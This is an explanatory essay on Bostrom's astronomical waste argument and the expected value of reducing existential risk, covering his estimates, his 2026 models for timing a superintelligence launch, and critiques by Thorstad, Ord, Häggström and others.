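# Astronomical waste and the expected value of reducing existential risk

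## Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Astronomical waste is an argument in moral philosophy about how much good the future could hold and what people alive today should do about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and it became part of the foundation of longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future deserve great moral weight. Bostrom argues that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and that an advanced civilization could use it to support an enormous number of people living good lives. Each year before humanity settles space, the lives that this energy could have sustained are lost. Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants the future to hold as many good lives as possible should care far more about whether humanity ever settles space than about when, even though these losses seem to be a reason to develop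 technology as fast as possible.

The argument concerns uncertain outcomes, so it uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives. An existential risk is a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. The term is broader than extinction risk, which is the risk that humanity dies out. A permanent collapse of civilization would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived.

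Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whether it is good to create happy people. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so creating happy lives adds value. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how well things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create people is no loss. Elliott (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, describes such views as permitting people to create good lives without requiring it, and argues against all varieties of them. Bostrom's main argument assumes the total view. He treats the person-affecting view separately and reaches a different conclusion.

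### Counting the lost lives

Bostrom limits his count to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and credits it with about 10¹³ stars. His higher estimate assumes that a mind can run on a computer. Drawing on published designs for planet-sized computers made with molecular nanotechnology, he supposes that a civilization could get 10⁴² operations per second out of each star. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough of the surroundings to give a mind ordinary experiences adds little to that. The number of minds that could run at any one time is then:

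10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. A century contains about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Bostrom offers a second estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person. If 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would lose over 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. The two population estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but for Bostrom's purposes it is enough that both are huge.

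On these figures alone, speed would be the clear priority. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add 10²⁹ lives, or 10¹³ on the biological estimate, and hardly any other form of philanthropy could match that.

### Trading delay against risk

What the count leaves out is the chance that settlement never happens at all. Delay costs a slice of the future, while an existential catastrophe costs nearly the whole of it. To compare the two, suppose that cosmic resources stay usable for L years, that a civilization gets the same value v from them in each year, and that humanity reaches them with probability p. With no delay, the expected value is p × v × L. Suppose next that humanity waits d years and in that time raises its chance of success by one percentage point. The expected value becomes (p + 0.01) × v × (L − d). The two are equal when

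d = 0.01 × L ÷ (p + 0.01)

The break-even delay does not depend on v, so uncertainty about how many people a star could support does not affect it. Since p + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, the delay is always at least a hundredth of L. If resources last a billion years, that minimum is 10 million years, which matches Bostrom's statement that one percentage point of risk reduction would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The break-even delay is about 12.3 million years when the chance of success rises from 80% to 81%, and about 91 million when it rises from 10% to 11%.

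Realistic choices involve a much smaller scale, since people today can perhaps shift the date of settlement by years or decades. Under the same assumptions, with an 80% chance of success, raising that chance by less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify a ten-year delay.

The billion-year assumption looks cautious compared with the philosopher Toby Ord's (2021) estimate, in *The Edges of Our Universe*, of how quickly the reachable part of the universe is shrinking. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, about three galaxies a year move permanently out of range of anything that could leave Earth, even at the speed of light. That is only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume, so a loss of 1% takes 50 million years. At Ord's rate, the step from 80% to 81% would justify a delay of about 62 million years, five times as long as in the example above.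 Ord's measure differs slightly from Bostrom's, since it counts galaxies that go out of reach and leaves out the starlight wasted in those that remain. It also relies on the standard cosmological model, and a universe whose expansion did not accelerate would need a new calculation. Long enough delays would still cause large losses. By Ord's figures, waiting a billion years forfeits about 20% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting 10 billion forfeits about 80%.

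A rougher estimate supports the same conclusion. *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, follows the researcher Paul Christiano in reasoning from the age of the universe. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so one should not expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential per year. A decade of delay would then lose a billionth of that potential. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade is an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

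Accelerating technology also changes the level of existential risk, since new technologies are the source of most of it, and this side effect can easily outweigh the time gained. Bostrom's count treats an earlier start as pure gain because the stars burn out at the same time whatever people do. But Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the value of faster progress depends crucially on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If all progress and the end both move ahead by a year, people go through the same history with one year missing. Ord thinks too little is known about the end to say whether faster progress would hasten it, which further weakens the argument for speed.

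Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who hold the total view should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He sums this up in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", which is closely related to the maxipok rule he set out at length in 2013.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by delaying space settlement, a loss he judged less important than reducing existential risk. Later writers often use it to mean the value lost if humanity never settles space or settles it badly, as when Carl Shulman wrote of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped humanity out. EA Forum contributors suggest "astronomical stakes" for this second meaning to avoid confusion, but many writers have kept the older phrase.

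### The moral premises

The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that a happy person counts for as much in a universe of trillions as in a village. Bostrom thinks the argument still works if value adds up imperfectly. Someone might value diversity, for example, and hold that each further billion people contributes less of it. The loss remains enormous as long as some significant part of what that person values keeps accumulating. The argument also does not require pleasure to be the only good. Friendship, noble character and the appreciation of beauty can count too.

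The argument also assumes that future goods keep their value. Bostrom says that some discounting of the future would not change his conclusion. This is plausible for the claim that the waste is huge, given numbers like 10³⁸, but the trade-off between delay and risk is much more sensitive to discounting. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, an improvement from 80% to 81% justifies a delay of only about 15 months, compared with 12.3 million years without discounting. Putting safety so far ahead of speed therefore requires a discount rate very close to zero. Utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods, but a reader who accepts it cannot use the 10-million-year figure.

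The last premise is that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption because people commonly judge even present lives worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably secure at least minimally good conditions. Some philosophers doubt that the future would be good on balance, and on their view the expected value of reducing existential risk could be negative.

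### Why existing people have a reason to hurry

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it harms people who already exist, and the 10³⁸ people who never come to exist are not victims. Bostrom estimates that if no one alive will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the about six billion lives in progress when he wrote. He ranks this with world poverty, hunger and disease as a very important concern, but not one that overrides all others.

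The argument changes if some people now alive might survive into the age of settlement, for instance because researchers learn to halt and reverse ageing. Given how badly people forecast technology, Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the probability of such survival below about 1%. Survivors could gain billions of subjective years of life with greatly expanded abilities, so even a small chance of surviving could have immense expected value. One objection is that extra resources do little for people who already have plenty. Bill Gates, for example, does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. Bostrom answers that it is far from clear that longer health and greater mental powers would lose their value in the same way.

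If he is right, existing people have a lot to lose from extinction and also from delay, because they die while they wait. When safety and speed conflict, someone who holds the total view should always choose safety, but someone who holds the person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### Superintelligence as a risky operation

Bostrom did not put numbers on that balance in 2003. In another paper that year, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), he defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and asked whether to hasten or delay it. He supplied numbers in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which examines the question solely from the standpoint of people who now exist. He compares humanity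 to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but the disease will kill the patient anyway, so the sensible questions are whether to operate and when.

His simplest model allows two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

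(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the medical assumption. If life expectancy after a successful launch were only 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to about 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In the next model, the risk of a fatal launch therefore falls by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the year's fall in risk outweighs the deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime. Under the formula in Bostrom's appendix, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk is about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, or about 3% if it falls by 50% a year. If progress is very slow, it is better to launch early because waiting barely reduces the risk. If progress is very fast, it is better to launch fairly early because the technology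 soon becomes safe enough.

Discounting future years of life generally lengthens the best delay, because it shrinks the value of the centuries to be gained but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. Assuming that life after a successful launch would be better, not just longer, shortens the best delay. The table shows some of the best delays from the forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

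| Risk of a launch today | Yearly safety progress | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life afterwards twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29.1 years | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |

The well-known 97% threshold is the figure most sensitive to these choices. Applying a 3% discount rate to the same launch-or-never comparison lowers it to about 44%. Quality of life matters less than one might expect. Once the life on offer is attractive enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the result, because the main concern is already to reach it alive. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch rather than a later one, because an impatient person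 dislikes waiting for the better life to begin.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and assuming a typical degree of this caution makes the best delay somewhat longer in most cases. In the case with 50% risk and 10% progress, with discounting and doubled quality of life, it rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off favors a shorter delay, because old and sick people have less time to wait.

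Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his analysis in which safety progress is uneven. He expects researchers to learn most in the first months after a system with the decisive capability exists, when they can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. After that, the returns diminish. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret programmes or by becoming a permanent ban, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

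### Objections to the 2026 models

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and abhorrent. He objects first to the focus on people alive today, which he finds uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. Bostrom states this restriction openly, but Häggström sees it as a deniability clause, because readers take away the call for speed and Bostrom can disown it as the output of a calculation. Häggström also cites cases in which the best choice is to launch immediately despite a 95% risk of doom. These cases are in Bostrom's tables, but they assume little or no safety progress and no discounting. With a 3% discount rate and no progress, the best choice at that risk is never to launch.

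Häggström's other objection applies whatever parameters are used. Bostrom adds up years of life and their quality, but people also care about other things, such as whether humanity survives after their own deaths. Häggström suggests that ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a shot at living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a step, and notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent. This objection seems harder to answer, because even a correct calculation of life expectancy does not entitle anyone to take the gamble on everyone else's behalf.

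A different objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model then treats a 97% risk of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second plan monstrous, yet a reader who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first one worse, because the second leaves survivors who can carry on. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and was never meant to show what risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat a lottery that selects people to kill differently from letting technology proceed, and that people who care about equality may object to the unequal outcomes. Given this reply, anyone who quotes the 97% figure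 as a tolerable level of risk is misusing it.

One critic, commenting on the forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that by the same reasoning people in any past century might have been right to gamble the whole human future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom had already told another commenter, who found the person-affecting stance unpersuasive, that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He regards the interests of existing people as one possible component of a more complex moral view, and thinks it useful to work out what each component implies before combining them. Others have been less careful to keep the components separate. The pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues against pausing AI with the line that if no one builds it, everyone dies, which closely resembles one of Bostrom's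 own. Bostrom had originally planned to analyse timing from the impersonal standpoint as well, but deferred this to future work that he said might never get done. His 2026 models therefore don't change the 2003 result for the total view, on which waiting the few years or decades in dispute loses almost nothing.

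## What a small cut in risk is worth

On the total view, even a small gain in safety justifies an enormous delay. But money and effort could also go to other good causes, and comparing safety with those requires an estimate of what a small gain is worth in lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimated what humanity would lose in an existential catastrophe and multiplied that by the reduction in risk. He built on the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the second also destroys the rest of human history.

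### Bostrom's estimates and their products

Bostrom's lowest estimate leaves out space settlement and computer-based minds. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, the future holds 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He estimates at least 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans spread across the accessible universe, assuming that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. Bostrom admits that these assumptions are debatable, but an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly change the conclusion. If future minds run mainly on computers, the figure rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The 2003 estimate of 10³⁸ lives was for one century in one supercluster, while these totals cover the whole future.

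Bostrom then multiplies. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so on the lowest estimate a cut of that size is worth

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million lives. For the largest estimate he supposes only a 1% chance that the figure is correct, and a cut of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

10⁵² lives × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

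Bostrom describes this second result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his own figures imply a number ten billion times larger. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, since either number far exceeds the billion lives saved in a certain rescue. He suggests that if someone did save a billion lives, the side effects on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved.

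### Thorstad's three objections

David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that estimates like these are too high by many orders of magnitude. He grants the total view and the use of expected value, and for simplicity treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. His objections concern how long humanity will last and how many people there will be.

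Thorstad first distinguishes cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the whole future, from period risk, the chance that it happens within one stretch of time, such as a century. Bostrom's first product treats a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk as a 10⁻⁸ chance of saving all 10¹⁶ lives, which makes sense only for cumulative risk. If each of N centuries carries the same risk r, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long requires a risk of less than two in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, but the exact figure is closer to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.) Participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Achieving a seemingly tiny cut in cumulative risk would therefore mean lowering the risk per century about 100,000-fold from that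 level and keeping it there, which Thorstad doubts that anyone alive today can do.

Toby Ord replied in a comment on the paper that the person cutting the risk does not have to bring this about. Bostrom needs only some chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk will later fall to such a level for other reasons. Ord thinks this is plausible because the nautilus family has survived for some 500 million years. His reply weakens the charge of confusion, but it does not by itself justify the figure of a hundred million lives. If the chance of lasting the billion years is one in a million, a cut of 10⁻⁸ in near-term risk saves 100 of Bostrom's Earth-bound lives in expectation. The estimate reaches a hundred million only if it includes the larger populations of a settled universe.

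Thorstad raised the same objection on a forum in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and a reader proposed splitting the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the next billion. Raising the overall chance by 10⁻⁸ then means raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01%. That is a much bigger change than Bostrom's phrasing suggests, but much smaller than a 100,000-fold reduction.

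Thorstad next objects that people who estimate the value of reducing one risk overlook the others. His example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its current level. They divide the cost by the expected number of life-years saved, assuming that, without extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. But humanity could survive a pandemic and still go extinct from another cause. Thorstad repeats the calculation with a total extinction risk of 20% per century, then adds the assumption that the spending lowers biological risk only in the present century. The table gives the cost per life-year saved.

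| Biological extinction risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk of 20% per century | Same, with the cut limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

The $5 in the top row looks like an error, since the formula gives 50 cents. Thorstad puts the best global health charities at about $100 per life-year, so every figure in the last column is worse. However, the result depends heavily on the assumed 20% risk per century. With a total risk of 1% per century, the top row stays at $50 or less even when the cut lasts only one century. Ord defended the original assumption of a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. He pointed out that even a 1-in-400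 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself bring humanity's expected lifespan above a million years.

The last objection is that Bostrom's figures describe how many people Earth or the universe could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people will have. The global fertility rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in many countries it is well below the level that keeps a population stable. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ would then save 200 to 300 future lives. High-fertility groups might eventually reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that their birth rates are falling too, and that children do not reliably inherit their parents' preference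 for large families.

Thorstad also tests an optimistic case. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models a civilization that spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Under cautious assumptions about the value of each settled star, spending on survival beats spending on global health if the risk of extinction stays below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes that settlers take a thousand years to fill a planet before anyone wants to move to the next star, five light-years away. This slows the expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

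The population objection is strongest against the Earth-bound estimate. Thorstad's demographic argument excludes digital minds, and he notes that a digital population designed to value expansion might come much closer to its maximum size than a human one. The 10⁵² figure counts only digital minds, so human birth rates provide little evidence about it.

### Why the level of risk cancels out

A simple model, originally Ord's, shows how much depends on the risk in later centuries. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, that each carries the same risk of extinction r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

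v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1% it is worth nearly 1,000v.

Suppose next that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, and leaves later centuries as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v × (1 − r) ÷ r for everything after it, which adds up to v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

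f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The gain does not depend on the level of risk. When risk is high, the same fractional cut removes more danger but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. A cut from 20% to 18% and a cut from 2% to 1.8% both gain 0.1v. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses this result to challenge people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In this model, no cut confined to the present century can be worth more than v. A large cut is still worth a great deal. But if v is ten billion people living for a hundred years, or 10¹² life-years, lowering the risk by a trillionth of its level gains one life-year, and helping a few people out of poverty may well do more good.

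Measuring the cut in percentage points makes high risk look even worse for the argument. The gain is then the size of the cut times v ÷ r, so one point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v and one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v. For Bostrom's billion people on Earth, at 20% risk in every century, a cut of 10⁻⁸ comes to

10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ lives ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives

instead of a hundred million.

Thorstad changes the model in several ways that raise the value of reducing risk. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the cut from 20% to 18% gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut gains 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, as it might during expansion into space, the cut gains about 60v. Without growth, lowering the risk by a tenth in every century, not just this one, gains only five-ninths of v, because humanity is still unlikely to last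 long at a risk of 18% per century. Growth makes an enormous difference only when risk is low. If value grows with the square and the risk is 0.02% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth five million v.

The model also assumes that a cut in risk lasts exactly one century. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends it to shorter and longer effects. A law may last five years before the next government repeals it, while an asteroid shield might work for thousands of years. If risk is constant, a five-year effect is worth roughly a twentieth as much as a century-long one.

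### The time of perils

The most important of these assumptions is that risk stays constant. Many people who think the present danger is high also think it will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a period in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

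Let the danger last N centuries at risk r, and let S be the value of the safe future after it. The same one-century cut now gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first term is never more than f × v, but the second can be very large. Suppose only this century is dangerous and later risk is 0.01% per century. Then S is 9,999v, and cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% gains 0.02v + 0.02 × 9,999v, or 200v, which is 2,000 times the gain under constant risk. The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks when the danger lasts longer or the later risk is higher.

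| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with one who faces it each day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do today, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy the time they have left.

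Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short or that the risk afterward will be low enough. Some hope that humanity will become wiser and more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, while a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad answers that the main dangers come from new technology, not from consumption, and that countries tend to underfund safety because most of the benefit goes to others. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 this century,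 compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the danger.

These are good reasons not to take the time of perils for granted, but weaker reasons to ignore it, because expected value averages over all the possibilities. Someone who gives a 5% chance to ten dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the cut from 20% to 18% at about 1.4v, fourteen times the constant-risk figure. The one-century scenario will at least double the constant-risk figure unless a sceptic gives it a probability below about 1 in 2,000.

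The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, applies this reasoning to Bostrom's largest numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before it gets there. Together these divide the value of averting a catastrophe by 100. If there is a 0.01% chance that 10⁵² lives are possible, the value of cutting risk by 10⁻²⁰ falls from 10²⁸ expected lives to 10²⁶. A reader objected that, besides a dangerous technology and a large future, the argument now needs some way of removing nearly all other risk, which many people and funders don't believe in.

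Thorstad answers replies of this kind by saying that assigning a probability to a model is no substitute for arguing for it. That is fair, but it applies equally to a probability close to zero, which a sceptic needs to keep the value low. Ord objected to the word "mistakes" in the title of Thorstad's paper, which alludes to Parfit's "Five mistakes in moral mathematics". The mistakes Parfit described were errors in moral reasoning, whereas Thorstad uses the same moral calculation as his opponents and changes the assumptions about future risk and population. The tables above support Ord, because the same cut is worth 0.1v or 200v under the same ethics, depending on what happens to risk after this century.

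### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Ord thought a better criticism might accept the estimates as averages but question whether averages should guide the decision, since most of the expected value comes from a few extremely long futures. In a note to his 2013 calculation, Bostrom acknowledged important unresolved issues about infinite values and extremely small chances, but he left them aside.

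Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to decide how much weight to give tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. A dying person holds a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

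Every theory of how to value such prospects has one of three unwelcome implications. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up a sure good, however great, for a minute chance of a sufficiently large one. On a timid theory, one of the swaps is not worth making, so a tiny loss of probability can outweigh any increase in the prize. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Expected value combined with the total view is reckless about creating good lives, because each additional life adds as much value as the last and there is no upper limit. Bostrom's second product relies on value growing in this way.

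Timidity also has strange results. Suppose a lottery saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. Changing it would save 10,000 lives in 99% of the winning cases and 999 in the other 1%. The change can be repeated, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, and each step looks like a clear improvement. After a thousand steps, the lottery saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and none otherwise. A timid theory has to say that at least one of these steps is not an improvement. Timidity can even make the value of helping people here depend on how many happy lives exist in distant galaxies that nobody can affect.

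Ignoring probabilities below some threshold does not work either. Every outcome is extremely unlikely if described in enough detail, so the rule would leave nothing to consider. Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity, since any chance of an infinite payoff beats every finite one. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and counts it in favour of reducing existential risk. But one commenter pointed out that if a small chance of infinite value makes one action infinitely good in expectation, the alternatives have such a chance too, so expected value can't rank them.

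Tarsney's paper examines how far the case for reducing risk depends on such long shots. It compares two ways of spending $1 million. A global health charity could use the money to buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. If the money went to preventing extinction instead, it would pay for about two trillionths of humanity's working hours over the next thousand years, which Tarsney takes to raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Preventing extinction can still be the better use of the money if humanity goes on to settle space and later risk is low. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes someone who assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a later extinction risk of at most one in a million per year, and 1 in a million to a future in which the average star supports 10²⁵ lives at a time. On those assumptions, spending on preventing extinction is over a hundred billion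 times better than giving to the health charity.

If those two probabilities are independent, the $1 million has about a 2 × 10⁻²³ chance of securing that future, roughly a tenth of the odds on the devil's last ticket. Tarsney concludes that the case for putting the far future first looks robust for anyone willing to act on such small probabilities. For anyone else, the case depends on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious, such as a low risk of extinction in later centuries.

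Some decisions about existential risk involve better odds than these. A programme that cut this century's risk from 20% to 18% would have a 1-in-50 chance of preventing extinction. Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10% chance of being true would put the probability of both preventing extinction and reaching the safe period at no more than 1 in 500. People routinely insure their homes against less likely events. A government weighing such a programme can therefore set aside the problem of the devil's tickets and focus on whether the time of perils hypothesis is true, but a donor with $1 million has to consider both.

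## Whether human survival has positive expected value

All the estimates so far assume that the average future life would be good. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, meaning that it is easily met. But if it is false, the hundred million lives he expected even a tiny cut in extinction risk to save would contain more suffering than happiness, and the size of the future would become a reason against preventing extinction.

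*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, argues in detail that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They accept the total view for most of their argument, and they assume that nearly all future beings will live in futures where humanity's descendants settle space. They judge outcomes by what people would want after long, well-informed reflection. Their arguments differ greatly in strength.

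### Extrapolating from today's world

Suppose that humanity spreads through space much as it is now, taking its farm animals and wildlife along. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think human lives are good on average. When researchers asked Americans how they felt at various moments of the day, average happiness was 65 out of 100. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. But people can go on living out of fear or duty when their lives are bad, and large surveys such as the Gallup World Poll leave out people in prisons and psychiatric hospitals.

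The world looks worse when animals are counted. For every person alive there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that the average factory-farmed animal has a life not worth living. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the suffering animal farming causes may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Wild animals are far more numerous, with 100 million to 10 billion insects and spiders per person, and many die painful deaths soon after birth.

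The total therefore depends on how much an insect counts compared with a person. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the future is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Suppose a person has a million times as many neurons as an insect. One person then counts as much as a million insects on the first method and a thousand on the second. If there are 100 million insects per person, they outweigh the person by 100 to 1 on the first method and 100,000 to 1 on the second. Because the insects outweigh the person on both methods, the positive result also depends on other inputs, such as how far the number of animals per person will fall and how bad an insect's life is. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in these inputs and leave open whether the total is positive or negative.

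If humanity stayed on Earth, concern for wild animals might favour its survival. People destroy habitats, so fewer wild animals come into existence, which is a benefit if most of those lives are bad. Settling space could easily reverse this. A one-in-a-million chance that settlers stock a million planets with wildlife would add as much expected suffering as all of Earth's wild animals endure now.

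### What future agents will want

Future civilizations will probably differ too much from today's for extrapolation to be a good guide, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz's second approach is to consider what the agents in control will want. Those agents might share the values that people today would reach on reflection, care about unrelated things, or want the exact opposite. The last is very unlikely because there are so many possible goals. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have no special dislike of happy people.

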